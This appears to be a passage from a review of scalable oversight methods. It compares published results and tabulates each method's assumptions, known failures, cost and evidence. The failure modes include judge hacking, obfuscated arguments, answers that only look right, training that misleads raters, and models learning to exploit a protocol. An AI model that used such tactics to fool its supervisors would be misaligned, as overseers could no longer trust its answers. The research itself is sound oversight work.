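The published results can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things. Jiang and colleagues report that a judge was 62.1% accurate on questions where exactly one model was right, while Engels and colleagues estimate a 51.7% chance of winning every game in a chain. Gho and colleagues measured improvement over a model's first answer, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often accepted answers were right. A fair comparison would use the same models, questions and amount of computation for every method, and count wrong approvals separately. It would also require training the models against each method, since a protocol that works with cooperative models may fail once they learn to exploit it.

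In this table, cost means the work for each question unless it mentions training.

| Method | What the supervisor sees | Main assumption | Known failure | Relative cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback | The answer | The supervisor can recognise a good answer | Rewards answers that only look right | Lowest | Useful help from an unreliable assistant (Bowman and colleagues), but training can mislead raters (Wen and colleagues) |
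| Critique model | The answer and its alleged faults | The supervisor can check each fault | Invented or missed faults | Low | One critique gives most of debate's benefit (Elasky and colleagues) |
| Debate | Opposing arguments | An honest debater can expose a lie to the judge | Judge hacking and obfuscated arguments | Medium; high in training | Better answers than RLAIF in training (Kenton and colleagues) |
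| Recursive reward modelling | The answer and helpers' assessments | Helpers stay reliable at each level | Errors carry over to later levels | High in training | Mainly the original proposal |
| Iterated amplification | Answers to smaller questions | The parts are easier than the whole | Circular or misleading splits | High in training | Mixed results from judging separate steps (Saunders and colleagues) |
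| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Examples to label | The strong model won't copy the supervisor's errors | Learns systematic errors | Low | Strong models can outperform their supervisors (Burns and colleagues) |
| Prover-verifier game | A written solution | A verifier trained on known answers works on new ones | Clear but wrong solutions | High in training, low in use | Solutions that people can check more easily (Kirchner and colleagues) |
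| Market making | All the adversary's arguments | The judge ends up with the right belief | Half-truths and circular support | High in training, low in use | Mixed gains without training (Gho and colleagues) |
| Disagreement resolution | A discussion that usually ends in agreement | The models are honest | Agreement on a wrong answer | Medium | Better than debate with weak judges (Jiang and colleagues) |
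| Questioning a single model | Replies to selected checks | Checks have a known chance of exposing errors | Too many checks, or checks the supervisor can't do | Low to very high | Proofs, and mixed results with model verifiers (Zhang and colleagues) |
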